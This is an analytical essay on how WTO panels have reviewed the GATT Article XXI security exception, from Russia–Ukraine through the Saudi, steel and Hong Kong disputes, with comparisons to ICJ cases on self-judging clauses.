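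The objection has some procedural force, because a party that relies on a defence normally has to prove it. Here, though, the relevant facts were public and one side had already put them on file, so ignoring them would have led to a finding that everyone knew was false. An emergency that rests on intelligence only the invoking state holds would be a harder case. The panel never ruled on whether Article XXI(a) excused Russia's silence. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen cite the lawyer Van Damme, who warns that complainants would lose much of their ability to answer the defence if invoking paragraph (a) were enough to discharge the burden of proof. They also cite Hahn, another lawyer, who suggested in 1991 that a state which refuses all information might forfeit the protection of the article.

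### Good faith and the sliding scale

The panel defined essential security interests as those relating to the "quintessential functions of the state", namely protecting its territory and population from external threats and keeping order at home (para. 7.130). It left it "in general" to each member to define its own particular interests, because these depend on the state's situation and perceptions (para. 7.131).

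Good faith limits which concerns a state may treat as essential security interests. The panel gave the glaring example of a government that escapes its commitments by "re-labelling trade interests" as security (7.133). The invoking state must therefore describe its security interests well enough "to demonstrate their veracity" (7.134).

How much the invoking state must say about its security interests depends on the emergency (para. 7.135). In an armed conflict, or a breakdown of public order in or near that state, the interests at stake are usually obvious, so a brief indication is enough. A government that closes its border beside a battlefield, for example, hardly needs to explain why. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the state must be. A government that blocks imports of network equipment during a dispute over espionage would have to name the interest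 it believes is threatened.

The panel placed the situation in Ukraine "very close to the 'hard core' of war or armed conflict". Russia had never stated its interests outright, but it had referred to the security of its border. The panel found this reference "minimally satisfactory in these circumstances" despite its "allusiveness" (7.136–7.137). The panel also noted that Russia had adopted the 2016 restrictions under a law that allows economic sanctions in response to threats to its security.

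By its terms, the scale applies only to how a state describes its interests and does not require a closer link between those interests and the measure. It may still have that effect, because a panel can test a measure more easily against a specific interest than against a vague one. But Russia's case was so near one end of the scale that the panel did not have to show what it would require at the other. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen treat this as an open question.

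### The plausibility test

Good faith also governs the connection between the interests and the measures. At paragraph 7.138, the panel reduced this to "a minimum requirement of plausibility", meaning that the measures must not be implausible as protection for the interests the state has put forward. Ukraine had suggested the word in its closing arguments, but for a more demanding test. It wanted the panel to ask whether Russia could plausibly have concluded that the restrictions were necessary, while the panel asked only whether they could plausibly protect those interests.

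The panel asked whether the restrictions were "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security (7.139). Ukraine described the 2016 restrictions as retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that they were an immediate response to that agreement but called this "only a partial explanation". It reasoned that Ukraine's choice of the European Union over the Eurasian Economic Union was itself connected to the change of government, the deterioration in relations and the sanctions (7.141–7.142).

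The 2014 restrictions were easier to connect to the emergency. They stopped traders from evading Russia's import bans, which responded to sanctions that other countries had imposed because of the emergency (7.143). All the restrictions also limited the transit of goods from Ukraine while the security of the shared border was in doubt. Some trade continued across parts of that border, but the panel did not think this made Russia's purpose implausible (7.145).

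The panel left the remaining question of necessity to Russia (paragraph 7.146), because otherwise the words "which it considers" would have no legal effect. It distinguished an earlier arbitration over the European Communities' banana imports, in which the arbitrators had reviewed what a party "considers". The provision in that case required the party to follow listed principles in making its decision, and Article XXI imposes no such requirement.

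Russia won the case even though the panel rejected its main legal argument. The panel found that the exception covered the restrictions and made no recommendation against them. It added that in normal times Ukraine would have had a prima facie case under Article V against all three sets of restrictions. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

| Element | Who decides | How strictly a panel checks | Paragraphs |
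|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's own jurisdiction | Panel | In full | 7.53–7.58, 7.102–7.104 |
| Whether there is a war or other emergency | Panel | In full, on objective evidence | 7.71–7.77, 7.111–7.123 |
| Whether the state took the measure during it | Panel | In full, by comparing dates | 7.70, 7.124–7.125 |
| Which security interests are essential | Invoking state | For good faith; the state must explain more the further the emergency is from armed conflict | 7.130–7.137 |
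| Whether the measure protects those interests | Invoking state, within limits the panel enforces | Only for plausibility | 7.138–7.145 |
| Whether the measure is necessary | Invoking state | Not at all | 7.146–7.147 |

### The American grammatical argument

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which argues WTO cases for the United States, attacked the ruling two months later while defending American tariffs on steel and aluminium against a complaint by China. USTR's first written submission in that case, *United States* (2019), accused the panel of abandoning the text. According to USTR, the panel admitted that the words could support the broadest reading, then overrode them by appealing to the "logical structure" of the article. USTR pointed out that the panel discussed this structure in three sentences, two of which were rhetorical questions.

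USTR reads all of paragraph (b) as depending on the state's judgment. The action is one that the state "considers necessary", and the interests are "its" interests. The phrases about fissionable materials and military supplies directly follow "essential security interests", so they describe kinds of interest. A state that defines its own interests also decides whether they are of those kinds. The phrase about war and emergency begins with "taken", so it describes the action. In USTR's view, the three subparagraphs guide a state in using the exception, and a panel cannot enforce them.

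USTR also compared Article XXI with other provisions. Article XX allows various measures that are "necessary" but omits "it considers". The DSU's rule on complaints that do not allege a breach applies where a "party considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that certain conditions hold. USTR reasoned that negotiators therefore knew how to add a panel's check to a party's view, and did not do so in Article XXI. A state may also withhold any information under Article XXI(a), so a panel may have no facts to review. USTR took this as a sign that negotiators did not design paragraph (b) for review.

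The complaint about brevity is fair for paragraph 7.65, but the panel then gave other reasons, including the factual nature of war and the purpose of the WTO agreements. The comparison with the DSU rule is also weaker than it looks, because negotiators wrote that rule for the new WTO decades after others had drafted Article XXI. The DSU also contains no exemption for security disputes, which supports the panel.

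USTR's reading of the clause's grammar tends to support the panel on emergencies. To show how the clause works, USTR rewrote it to say that nothing prevents a state from "taking, in time of war or other emergency in international relations, any action" that it considers necessary. This version places the reference to war or other emergency before the state's judgment and outside it. The state judges whether the action is necessary, but nothing in the wording suggests that it also judges whether a war or other emergency exists.

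The argument is stronger for the subparagraphs on nuclear materials and military supplies. If those phrases describe interests, and the panel was right to let states define their interests, some of that discretion might extend to these two subparagraphs. The panel stated its conclusion for all three subparagraphs (7.101), but only the third was at issue. The American delegation of 1947 had understood "relating to" as describing the measure, which counts against USTR's reading.

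USTR's account also reveals a gap in the panel's reasoning. Many rules of international law bind states even though no court enforces them. The need to give the subparagraphs some effect therefore shows that they restrict what a state may lawfully do, but it doesn't by itself show that a panel may decide whether the state has complied. To establish that power, the panel had to rely on the DSU, which gives panels authority over disputes under the GATT and makes no exception for Article XXI.

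The panel reached a finding on the emergency without any confidential Russian information. Article XXI(a) therefore did not make review impossible in this dispute, though it may make review difficult in others.

### Is the plausibility test too weak?

Other critics accept that a panel may review security measures but complain that this one hardly reviewed Russia's. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen cite Lapa, who argued in 2020 that the panel demanded so little detail from Russia that the defence became easy to establish. Lapa also asked why, if the traffic was a danger, Russia had only restricted it instead of stopping it altogether.

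Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen add that the panel's assessment was circular. The test at 7.138 concerns the link between a measure and a security interest, but because Russia had said so little about its interests, the panel mostly examined the link between the restrictions and the emergency. Almost anything one government does to another during a crisis, including commercial retaliation, has some connection with that crisis. A state that used a war on one border to justify a tariff on a distant country's shoes would fail the test, but a state that used the war to settle a trade quarrel with its opponent could well pass.

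They try to show with an economic study that Russia did something of this kind. The most telling evidence is Russia's choice of goods. The July 2016 ban covered goods subject to import duty, and some distinctions in the tariff schedule have no apparent relation to security. For example, the ban covered railway passenger coaches with a top speed between 140 and 250 kilometres an hour, which carry a 10 percent duty, but not coaches that can reach 250 or more, which are duty-free. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen find it implausible that only dutiable goods threatened Russia, and conclude that economic and geopolitical motives explain the choice.

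They also found that Ukrainian exports to Kazakhstan fell by 44 percent in 2016, from $713 million to $400 million, and exports to the Kyrgyz Republic fell by 47 percent. In 2017 Ukraine's exports began to recover in its other markets, even in Russia, but not in these two. The detour through Belarus adds about 600 kilometres, or 17 percent, to the journey from Kyiv to the Kazakh capital.

The trade figures are weak evidence of Russia's motive and imperfect evidence of the restrictions' effect. Ukraine's exports to Kazakhstan had already dropped by 49 percent in 2014, when the first restrictions were in force for only the last weeks of the year, and they dropped by another third in 2015. The war had also damaged Ukraine's economy in general. The fact that exports did not recover in 2017 is better evidence that the 2016 restrictions did harm, but it does not establish motive, since a genuine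 security measure can harm trade just as much.

The choice of goods is harder to explain. One possible explanation is customs enforcement. Traders could avoid a duty or an import ban by declaring goods as in transit and then selling them in Russia, and Russia's prime minister had reportedly expressed concern about European goods entering disguised as Ukrainian ones. For the banned goods, restricting transit would help enforce Russia's response to sanctions, as the panel found for the 2014 restrictions. For the dutiable goods, it looks more like protecting revenue and domestic producers, the kind of interest the panel said a state may not re-label as an essential security interest. The panel did not discuss the two classes separately.

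Alternatively, Russia may have meant to put economic pressure on an adversary. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen observe that most of Ukraine's leading exports to the two countries were dutiable, so a ban on dutiable goods would hit most of the traffic. They add that the panel never decided whether weakening an opponent's economy counts as protecting one's own security. If it does, the distinction between fast and slow coaches proves little, because wartime embargoes have always stopped harmless goods along with dangerous ones. If it doesn't, the ban on dutiable goods should probably have failed.

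Lapa's question about a full embargo is less damaging. Article XXI lets the invoking state decide what is necessary, which includes how far to restrict trade, and a government that does less harm than it could is not obviously acting in bad faith. This is also an argument against applying the stricter necessity test from Article XX, under which a panel weighs a measure's contribution to its aim against its effect on trade. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen raise the possibility of using that test but acknowledge the obstacle that Article XX lacks the words "which it considers". They conclude that the ruling "failed economic scrutiny" yet stayed within the legal design of Article XXI.

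The panel could have questioned Russia further without second-guessing its judgment of what was necessary. Article 13 of the DSU lets a panel seek information from any relevant source, and Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen argue that the panel should have used this power. Asking Russia why it had selected goods by their duty status would have tested whether its stated purpose was honest, which is what good-faith review is meant to do. Russia might well have refused to answer, and the panel would then have had to decide what Article XXI(a) allows.

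## What happened when later panels ruled against the invoking state?

Russia won in 2019, so it had nothing to comply with. The next six panel reports on a security exception went wholly or partly against the invoking state, one against Saudi Arabia in June 2020 and five against the United States in December 2022. Each panel followed the 2019 ruling and decided for itself whether there was an emergency. None of the six reports became binding, and the United States has since asked WTO members to end this kind of review.

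### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut its diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. Two months later a pirate service called beoutQ began broadcasting material belonging to the Qatari network beIN and other companies. Qatar complained under the TRIPS Agreement, the WTO's intellectual property treaty, whose Article 73 repeats the wording of GATT Article XXI.

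*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the panel's main findings, which concern two Saudi policies. "Anti-sympathy" measures exposed Saudi lawyers to legal risk if they helped Qataris, so beIN could not hire one to sue. The authorities also declined to prosecute beoutQ. Saudi Arabia and Qatar both accepted the 2019 panel's approach, and the new panel applied it in four steps, first asking whether there was an emergency.

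Saudi Arabia argued that cutting all ties was the "ultimate State expression" of an emergency. Qatar replied that the same act could not be both the emergency and the response to it, and Japan, a third party, called the argument circular. The panel relied on the break together with similar action by other governments and the accusations of terrorism, whose truth it did not examine. This reasoning only partly answers the objection, because Saudi Arabia was responsible for both the break and the accusations, and the other governments were on its side.

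The panel also accepted Saudi Arabia's stated interest in protecting itself "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism". The denial of legal help passed the plausibility test because it fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. The failure to prosecute beoutQ did not pass, because officials could have prosecuted without dealing with any Qatari. European football's governing body and other rights holders had given the Saudi authorities evidence of the piracy. The piracy also harmed companies from countries with which Saudi Arabia had no dispute.

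The plausibility test can exclude a measure with no visible link to the emergency, even if critics of the 2019 ruling were right to call it lenient. Saudi Arabia made the panel's task easier by declining to address the facts. It could have argued that piracy deprived a hostile state's broadcaster of income, since the 2019 panel never decided whether such economic pressure counts as protecting a state's own security.

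### Why steel overcapacity was not an emergency

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium under section 232 of a 1962 trade act, which allows import restrictions on national security grounds. It exempted several countries, including Australia and South Korea, and later raised the tariff on Turkish steel to 50 percent. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained separately (DS544, DS552, DS556 and DS564). The same three panelists heard all four disputes and issued their reports on 9 December 2022.

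The panelists first found that the tariffs exceeded the limits the United States had accepted and that the exemptions discriminated between countries. They then turned to the security exception, reversing the order the 2019 panel had used. The United States maintained that Article XXI was self-judging but also argued, in case the panel disagreed, that there was an emergency because producers, above all in China, could make far more steel than the world needed. As evidence, it cited a steel report by the US Department of Commerce and another by a G20 forum on excess capacity.

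The steel panels required a situation comparable to war in how severely it affected international relations. The panel that heard China's complaint concluded that the United States had not established one (WTO, 2022). It noted that the international statements in evidence covered steel among many other economic topics. In June 2018, for example, G7 leaders called on members of the steel forum to carry out its recommendations. Governments that make such requests of one another have a serious economic problem but are still cooperating to solve it.

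Under this test, the amount of surplus steel matters only if it changes how governments deal with one another. The surplus has not gone away. USTR cites an OECD estimate of 602 million tonnes of excess capacity in 2024. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) raises the question of how the case would have gone if the United States had named a different emergency. Rivalry with China, the obvious choice, would hardly have explained tariffs on Norwegian and Swiss metal.

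### Hong Kong and the "near-breakdown" test

The last of the six reports, in dispute DS597, concerned labels on goods from Hong Kong, which is part of China but a separate WTO member. Until 2020, its exports to the United States were marked "Hong Kong". In July 2020, after China imposed a national security law on the territory, the US president determined that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment, and its goods then had to be marked "China". In its report of 21 December 2022, the panel found that this treated Hong Kong's products worse than those of any other place, because only they had to carry another member's name.

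The United States said that the erosion of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong threatened its own security. The panel therefore had to decide how grave a situation must be to count as an emergency. It relied on the equally authoritative French and Spanish texts of the GATT, which refer to grave international tension, and treated war as the extreme example of an emergency. It concluded that the situation must be "of the utmost gravity", meaning "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states.

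This definition is stricter than the 2019 panel's, which included "heightened tension or crisis". It is looser in another respect, because the Hong Kong panel declined to say that an emergency must always involve defence or military interests. The panel compared its test to a thermometer, with friendly relations at one end and broken relations at the other. Most political tensions, even serious ones, would not be close enough to the broken end to count as an emergency. A state must also explain more the further its situation is from war.

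The panel considered how events in Hong Kong had affected relations between governments, rather than judging the events themselves. Much of the evidence against the United States came from American documents. A 2021 State Department report listed continuing agreements with Hong Kong on taxation, parcel delivery and air services, and a 2020 law on sanctions over Hong Kong excluded sanctions on imports of its goods. Those goods were still subject to the same duties as before, and no government had cut off diplomatic or economic relations, as Saudi Arabia had with Qatar. The panel disagreed with the European Union, which supports review by panels but thought there were significant signs of an emergency.

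Its reasoning makes sense as a way of interpreting evidence, because governments that go on trading and cooperating probably do not regard their relations as broken. But it could reward escalation, because a government that answers a crisis with one narrow measure will find it harder to prove an emergency than one that closes its borders and embassies.

| Dispute | Measure | Outcome of the security defence | What became of the report |
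|---|---|---|---|
| DS567, Qatar v. Saudi Arabia | Denying beIN legal help | Succeeded | Saudi appeal, then a settlement in 2022 |
| DS567, Qatar v. Saudi Arabia | Not prosecuting beoutQ | Failed: no plausible link to security | Saudi appeal, then a settlement in 2022 |
| DS544, DS552, DS556 and DS564, four members v. United States | Steel and aluminium tariffs | Failed: no emergency | US appeal |
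| DS597, Hong Kong v. United States | "China" label | Failed: no emergency | US appeal |

All these defences relied on the subparagraph about war and emergencies, a pattern that *The National Security Exception at the WTO* finds across invocations of Article XXI. The panels therefore did not need to apply the subparagraph on military supplies, which might seem a more natural basis for a steel tariff.

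### The appeal into the void

WTO members adopt a panel report automatically unless they all agree not to or a party appeals. An appeal postpones adoption until the Appellate Body, the WTO's permanent court of appeal, has ruled. That body needs three members to hear a case. It has had too few since December 2019 and none since late 2020, because appointments require consensus and the United States has blocked every one. A losing state can therefore stop a report from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody will hear, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void.

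The result resembles the veto that governments held under the GATT before 1989, but it is weaker. A government accused of breaking the rules can no longer stop a panel from sitting, limit what the panel examines or keep the panel's reasoning from the public.

In September 2026 the United States blocked the appointments for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia presented the proposal again on 24 November on behalf of 132 members, and the United States again refused. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators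 hear appeals between participants. The United States has not joined, so the governments that won against it could not use the arrangement.

Saudi Arabia appealed into the void first. It later resumed diplomatic relations with Qatar, and in April 2022 Qatar told the WTO that the two had agreed to end the dispute and that it would not seek adoption of the report. The United States announced its steel appeals on 27 January 2023 (Price, DeFrancesco and colleagues, 2023, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*). Kobayashi's case note on China's complaint confirms that members never adopted the panel report in that dispute because of the appeal (2024, *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*). The United States also appealed the Hong Kong report, and USTR's *Origin Marking Requirement* lists that dispute as "Pending".

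### What the findings achieved

The United States did not change its measures in response to the findings. On the day of the steel rulings, its trade spokesman, Adam Hodge, said the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" a member's response to security threats, Third World Network reported. According to Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*, he also said that the United States did not intend to remove the labeling requirement and would "not cede our judgment" on essential security to the WTO.

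Without an adopted report, a winning government cannot get WTO permission to retaliate, which normally means raising its own tariffs by an equivalent amount. It could retaliate without permission, based on the panel's findings. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* doubts that Norway, Switzerland or Türkiye would do so, but warns that inaction would let the U.S. tariffs stand.

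In 2018, before any ruling, China and Türkiye retaliated by raising duties on American goods. They argued that the US tariffs were really safeguards, the temporary import restrictions that WTO rules allow when a surge of imports harms an industry. An affected country may respond to some safeguards with duties of its own. The steel panel ruled in China's favor on the tariffs, but it also held that the safeguard rules did not apply, because the United States had acted under Article XXI. China therefore lost its main legal argument for retaliating.

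The settlement between Qatar and Saudi Arabia is the best result any of the complainants obtained. The ruling may have strengthened Qatar's position, but the reconciliation between the two governments is a simpler explanation for the settlement. An unadopted report can still serve as a basis for negotiation. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the WTO to delay considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese vehicles while they look for a solution.

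The reports have had a clearer effect on later panels. The Hong Kong panel used the complete break in relations between Saudi Arabia and Qatar as a benchmark for an emergency, although members had never adopted the report that described it. Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties in November 2026, so governments evidently still see some value in a ruling they may be unable to enforce.

### The American proposals

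After losing five times in one month, the United States began trying to change how panels read the security exceptions. In December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, it proposed that members adopt an interpretation that would stop panels from reviewing a state's invocation. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* quotes the part of the proposal that, in return, would allow injured countries to bring a non-violation complaint. John Leddy had described this form of redress to the GATT's negotiators in 1947.

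A non-violation complaint concerns a lost benefit, such as sales under a promised tariff, rather than a broken rule. If it succeeds, the government that took the measure may keep it, but the panel recommends a mutually satisfactory adjustment, which may include compensation. In effect, a government could decide for itself what its security required but might have to compensate others for the harm.

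The proposal would separate the cost of a security measure from the judgment behind it, and a panel can assess lost trade more comfortably than a threat. But while the Appellate Body is empty, a state that loses a non-violation case can also appeal into the void. The proposal would not have helped Qatar either, because when Qatar brought its case, members had agreed not to file non-violation complaints about intellectual property.

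The Trump administration returned to the subject in a December 2025 paper on WTO reform, in which USTR asked members to adopt a "shared understanding" that would prevent "second-guessing" of security decisions. According to a footnote, only the state can identify its security interests, judge which are essential and decide how to protect them. The list does not include deciding whether there is a war or an emergency, and it comes close to what the 2019 panel had already left to the invoking state.

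In March 2026 the United States explicitly called, in paragraphs 57 to 62 of its paper WT/GC/W/998, for an interpretation of the security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property that would let each member decide for itself both whether an action is necessary and whether "one of the required circumstances in the sub-paragraphs is present". A panel would only note in its report that the state had invoked the exception. Those paragraphs do not mention non-violation complaints or compensation. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the December 2024 offer still stands.

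### The vote, and the governments that would cast it

An authoritative interpretation is a decision by the WTO's members on what a WTO agreement means, and it binds later panels. Article IX of the agreement that established the WTO requires three-quarters of all members to approve one, which is 125 of the 166. The article also forbids using an interpretation to get around the procedure for amending the agreements. Opponents could argue that the American text would do this, since it would reverse the meaning every panel has given Article XXI.

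Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records that a day of conversations there on WTO reform produced "no meaningful outcome". The officials leading the talks issued reports in August, but by early September members had still not narrowed their differences. Members broadly agree on keeping consensus decision-making, so a contested vote is unlikely, and without a vote any single member can block the interpretation.

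Governments' arguments before panels suggest that the United States would also struggle to find 125 votes. The European Union maintains that panels may fully review whether an emergency exists, and took this position even when it sympathised with the American measure. Brazil, Canada, Japan, Norway and Singapore have also supported objective review of emergencies or the 2019 panel's definition of an emergency. China told the 2019 panel that it had jurisdiction but should use "extreme caution", and later praised the steel ruling as "objective and just". China could want more freedom once it is defending its own security measures.

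Russia argued in its own case that no panel could review its claim of an emergency. The panel applied an objective test anyway, and Russia won. Russia then told the Saudi panel that the existence of an emergency should be determined objectively. Bahrain, which had joined Saudi Arabia in breaking with Qatar, agreed with the United States that the exception is self-judging. The United Arab Emirates, another of Saudi Arabia's partners, accepted review of the emergency but urged caution about the plausibility test.

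### Is it futile to litigate essential security?

The March 2026 paper argues that litigation over essential security is "futile" because a ruling will not change a government's view of what its security requires, and no government should be expected to withdraw a measure it considers necessary. The American response to the five reports of 2022 fits this prediction but is poor evidence for the general claim, because the United States made sure that none of those reports became binding. Nobody knows whether it would have kept the "China" label if an adopted ruling had allowed Hong Kong to retaliate.

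A ruling can be useful even if the losing state keeps its measure, which is another weakness in the futility argument. It can establish that the other side has suffered a wrong and may restore the balance of trade concessions. The United States itself thought such rebalancing worthwhile in December 2024. If findings had no effect, the United States would have little reason to seek an interpretation that prevents panels from making them.

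Its objection that security cases drag a trade organisation into politics is stronger because it does not depend on whether states comply. Panels have tried to limit their involvement in politics by refusing to assign blame for the conflict in Ukraine or to rule on the accusations against Qatar. But a government that declares a security threat will probably still resent three trade specialists telling it that the situation is not grave enough to qualify.

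The main objection to the American position, which Ukraine raised in its case against Russia, is that the invoking state would be deciding its own case. Article 23 of the DSU requires members to take their disputes to the WTO rather than judge them alone. Norway (2021) told the steel panel that the case went "to the very heart" of the WTO as a system of binding and reciprocal obligations. Norway had reason to worry, because the United States had put a tariff on Norwegian metal in response to overcapacity that it attributed mainly to China. Under the March 2026 text, the panel could only have recorded that the United States had invoked the exception.

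The United States answered in the Hong Kong case that members had not invoked essential security in every dispute over the previous seventy years. This is a fair point against the prediction that states would use an unreviewed exception to escape all their obligations. During the decades when governments could block any ruling, most refrained from invoking the exception, partly because they expected others to do the same if they did. But this restraint is a policy choice that a new government can reverse. The steel tariffs covered a large volume of ordinary commercial trade, including trade with American allies.

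Elsewhere in its March 2026 paper, the United States objects to letting any WTO member declare itself a developing country and claim softer rules, and calls for objective criteria instead. USTR had already rejected the comparison with self-judged security claims in its December 2025 footnote, arguing that development can be measured while security is subjective. That argument is reasonable for a state's choice of interests and level of protection. It is less convincing for the existence of an emergency, which the Hong Kong panel assessed from tariff rates, agreements still in force and whether governments had broken off relations.

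## How do other courts review a state's own judgment?

The ICJ has dealt since the 1950s with governments that claimed to be their own judges, and investment tribunals have done so since 2005. Trade panels first faced such claims later. The clauses in these cases are worded differently, so comparing them helps show how much the words "it considers" matter. In one group of cases, several tribunals applied the same clause to the same economic crisis and reached different results.

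### Clauses without "it considers"

*Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) concerned American actions against Nicaragua's government, including the mining of its ports, attacks on its oil installations and the 1985 trade embargo. Part of Nicaragua's case rested on a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. According to Bahmaei and Sabzevari, the United States argued that this clause was self-judging although the text did not say so. The ICJ rejected the argument because the treaty, unlike GATT Article XXI, did not refer to what a party "considers necessary".

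The Court asked whether the risk to American security was reasonable, and whether the measures were necessary and not merely useful. The mining and the attacks failed this test outright. President Reagan had justified the embargo by declaring Nicaragua an extraordinary threat to national security, but the United States had been criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years. The Court had no evidence that those policies had become a threat in May 1985. The United States had stopped taking part in the case, so the ruling does not show how the Court would have weighed a serious attempt to prove the threat.

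The United States and Iran argued the point in *Oil Platforms* (2003), under a 1955 treaty between them with the same wording. The US Navy had destroyed Iranian offshore platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The United States asked for "a measure of discretion" in judging what its security required. The Court answered that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is strict and objective, and leaves no room for such discretion. It was not convinced by the evidence that Iran used the platforms for military purposes, and held that the clause did not justify the attacks.

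Iran still won no compensation, because the Court found that the attacks had not interrupted any commerce the treaty protected. The test was strict partly because of the law on the use of force, so the same strictness may not apply to a tariff or an asset freeze. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), which concerned an American order freezing Iranian state property, the Court allowed the United States some discretion under the same clause but would not rely on its assertions alone. The order cited money laundering and risks to the financial system, and the Court held that the United States had not shown that its security required the freeze.

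### Good faith and the duty to give reasons

The ICJ first reviewed a state's use of a "considers" clause in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). In November 2004, Djibouti asked for the French case file on the 1995 death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge working at Djibouti's justice ministry. Djibouti had concluded that he killed himself, but a French investigation found possible links to senior Djiboutian officials. Djibouti made its request under the 1986 convention on mutual assistance, which lets a state refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to harm its essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents.

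France argued that it alone could decide what would harm its interests. Djibouti replied that an unreviewable right to refuse would leave the convention without effect. The Court held that the clause gave France "very considerable discretion", but that France had to use that discretion in good faith and the Court could check whether it had.

The Court reviewed France's refusal only lightly. Djibouti asked why France could not remove the sensitive papers and send the rest. Relying on France's own pleadings, the Court accepted that intelligence material appeared throughout the file. Less than two weeks before the refusal, a senior official at the French justice ministry had written that he had asked for a copy to be sent by the end of February 2005. The Court did not treat this as a binding promise, because the decision belonged to the investigating judge. It concluded that the refusal fell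 within the clause.

France nevertheless lost on a separate point. Article 17 of the convention requires a state to give reasons for any refusal, and France had told Djibouti only that it regretted being unable to comply. France produced another letter that cited the security clause, but could not show that Djibouti had received it. The Court said that citing the clause would not have been enough anyway, and that France owed Djibouti a brief explanation. An explanation helps a state show its good faith and lets the requesting state change its request to avoid the grounds for refusal.

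A duty to give reasons is easier to enforce than a limit on discretion, because a court can see whether a government explained itself without deciding whether the explanation was right. A duty that applies when the state acts also makes it harder for the state to invent a justification once someone sues. The American asset freeze failed partly because the reasons in the order did not match the defence the United States made in court. However, the remedy for breaching the duty is weak. Djibouti obtained a declaration that France had broken Article 17 but never received the file.

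The Court has also applied good faith where a treaty gives a state discretion without using the word "considers". In *Equatorial Guinea v. France* (2020), it held that France could object to the use of a Paris mansion as an embassy if its objection was timely and neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. France won by nine votes to seven. Much of the disagreement was about whether diplomatic law let France object at all, so the close vote is little evidence of how demanding good-faith review should be.

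### Checking whether whaling is research

Some clauses give a state discretion over one element but don't say whether it has discretion over another. The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Japan relied on this provision to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean after an international moratorium on commercial whaling. Its second research programme there, which began in 2005, set annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the programme was not for research.

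In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ held that the purpose of a permit could not depend simply on the permitting government's own view. Japan at first argued that the Court should ask only whether the decision to grant a permit was arbitrary or in bad faith, but by the end of the hearings it accepted that the decision must be objectively reasonable. The Court asked whether the whaling programme's design and operation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

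Under this test, the judges compared the programme with Japan's own account of it, so they did not have to decide what counts as good science or what Japan's real motives were. Japan had given little consideration to non-lethal methods and had not adequately explained its sample sizes. It had also killed far fewer whales than it said the research needed, and no humpbacks at all, yet had not changed the research plan. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers relevant to its aims. By twelve votes to four, the Court held that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

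The reasoning is close to the WTO panels' treatment of emergencies, since in both cases the judges limited the state's discretion to what the treaty's words granted. But the whaling test is much more demanding than the plausibility test. Killing whales and studying their remains could plausibly serve research, so a tribunal applying only the plausibility test would probably have ruled for Japan. The court's objective review led Japan to end the programme and begin a smaller one in 2015, but it did not stop Japan from leaving the whaling convention in 2019.

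### Lauterpacht's argument that such a clause is void

In *Norwegian Loans* (1957), the ICJ faced a self-judging limit on its jurisdiction. France had sued Norway on behalf of French bondholders who wanted payment in gold. France's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded matters within national jurisdiction "as understood by" the French government. These declarations apply reciprocally, so Norway could rely on the French exclusion, and the Court dismissed the case.

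Lauterpacht agreed with the dismissal but thought the French declaration was void. He objected to duties that depend on one party's will, and he also relied on Article 36(6) of the Court's Statute, under which the Court settles any dispute about its own jurisdiction. A state cannot accept that rule and reserve the decision for itself. The Court also could not delete the exclusion and enforce the rest, since France would not have accepted jurisdiction without it.

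He also rejected good faith as a basis for review. The declaration gave the decision to France, and he thought the Court would be rewriting the declaration if it reviewed whether France's understanding was reasonable. Although Norway was relying on the exclusion, it took a more moderate position. It told the Court that using the exclusion in a case that was plainly not domestic would be an abuse of rights, and that the Court could act on that abuse.

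The Court has never adopted Lauterpacht's argument, mainly because it has never had to decide the point. In *Norwegian Loans*, neither side challenged the exclusion, because France had written it and Norway was relying on it. In *Interhandel* (1959), a dispute over Swiss-owned assets that the United States had seized during the Second World War, the Court dismissed the Swiss claim because the owner had not finished its litigation in American courts. Three other judges agreed with Lauterpacht that the similar American exclusion was invalid, but two of those three would have kept the rest of the declaration.

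Bulgaria then used the United States' own exclusion against it. The United States had sued Bulgaria for shooting down an Israeli airliner in 1955 with Americans on board, and Bulgaria replied that the matter was domestic. The United States first argued that Bulgaria could not make such a determination arbitrarily. In 1960 it withdrew both the argument and the case, and said that a determination barred jurisdiction whether or not it was arbitrary. Winning on its first argument would have allowed the Court to review future American determinations.

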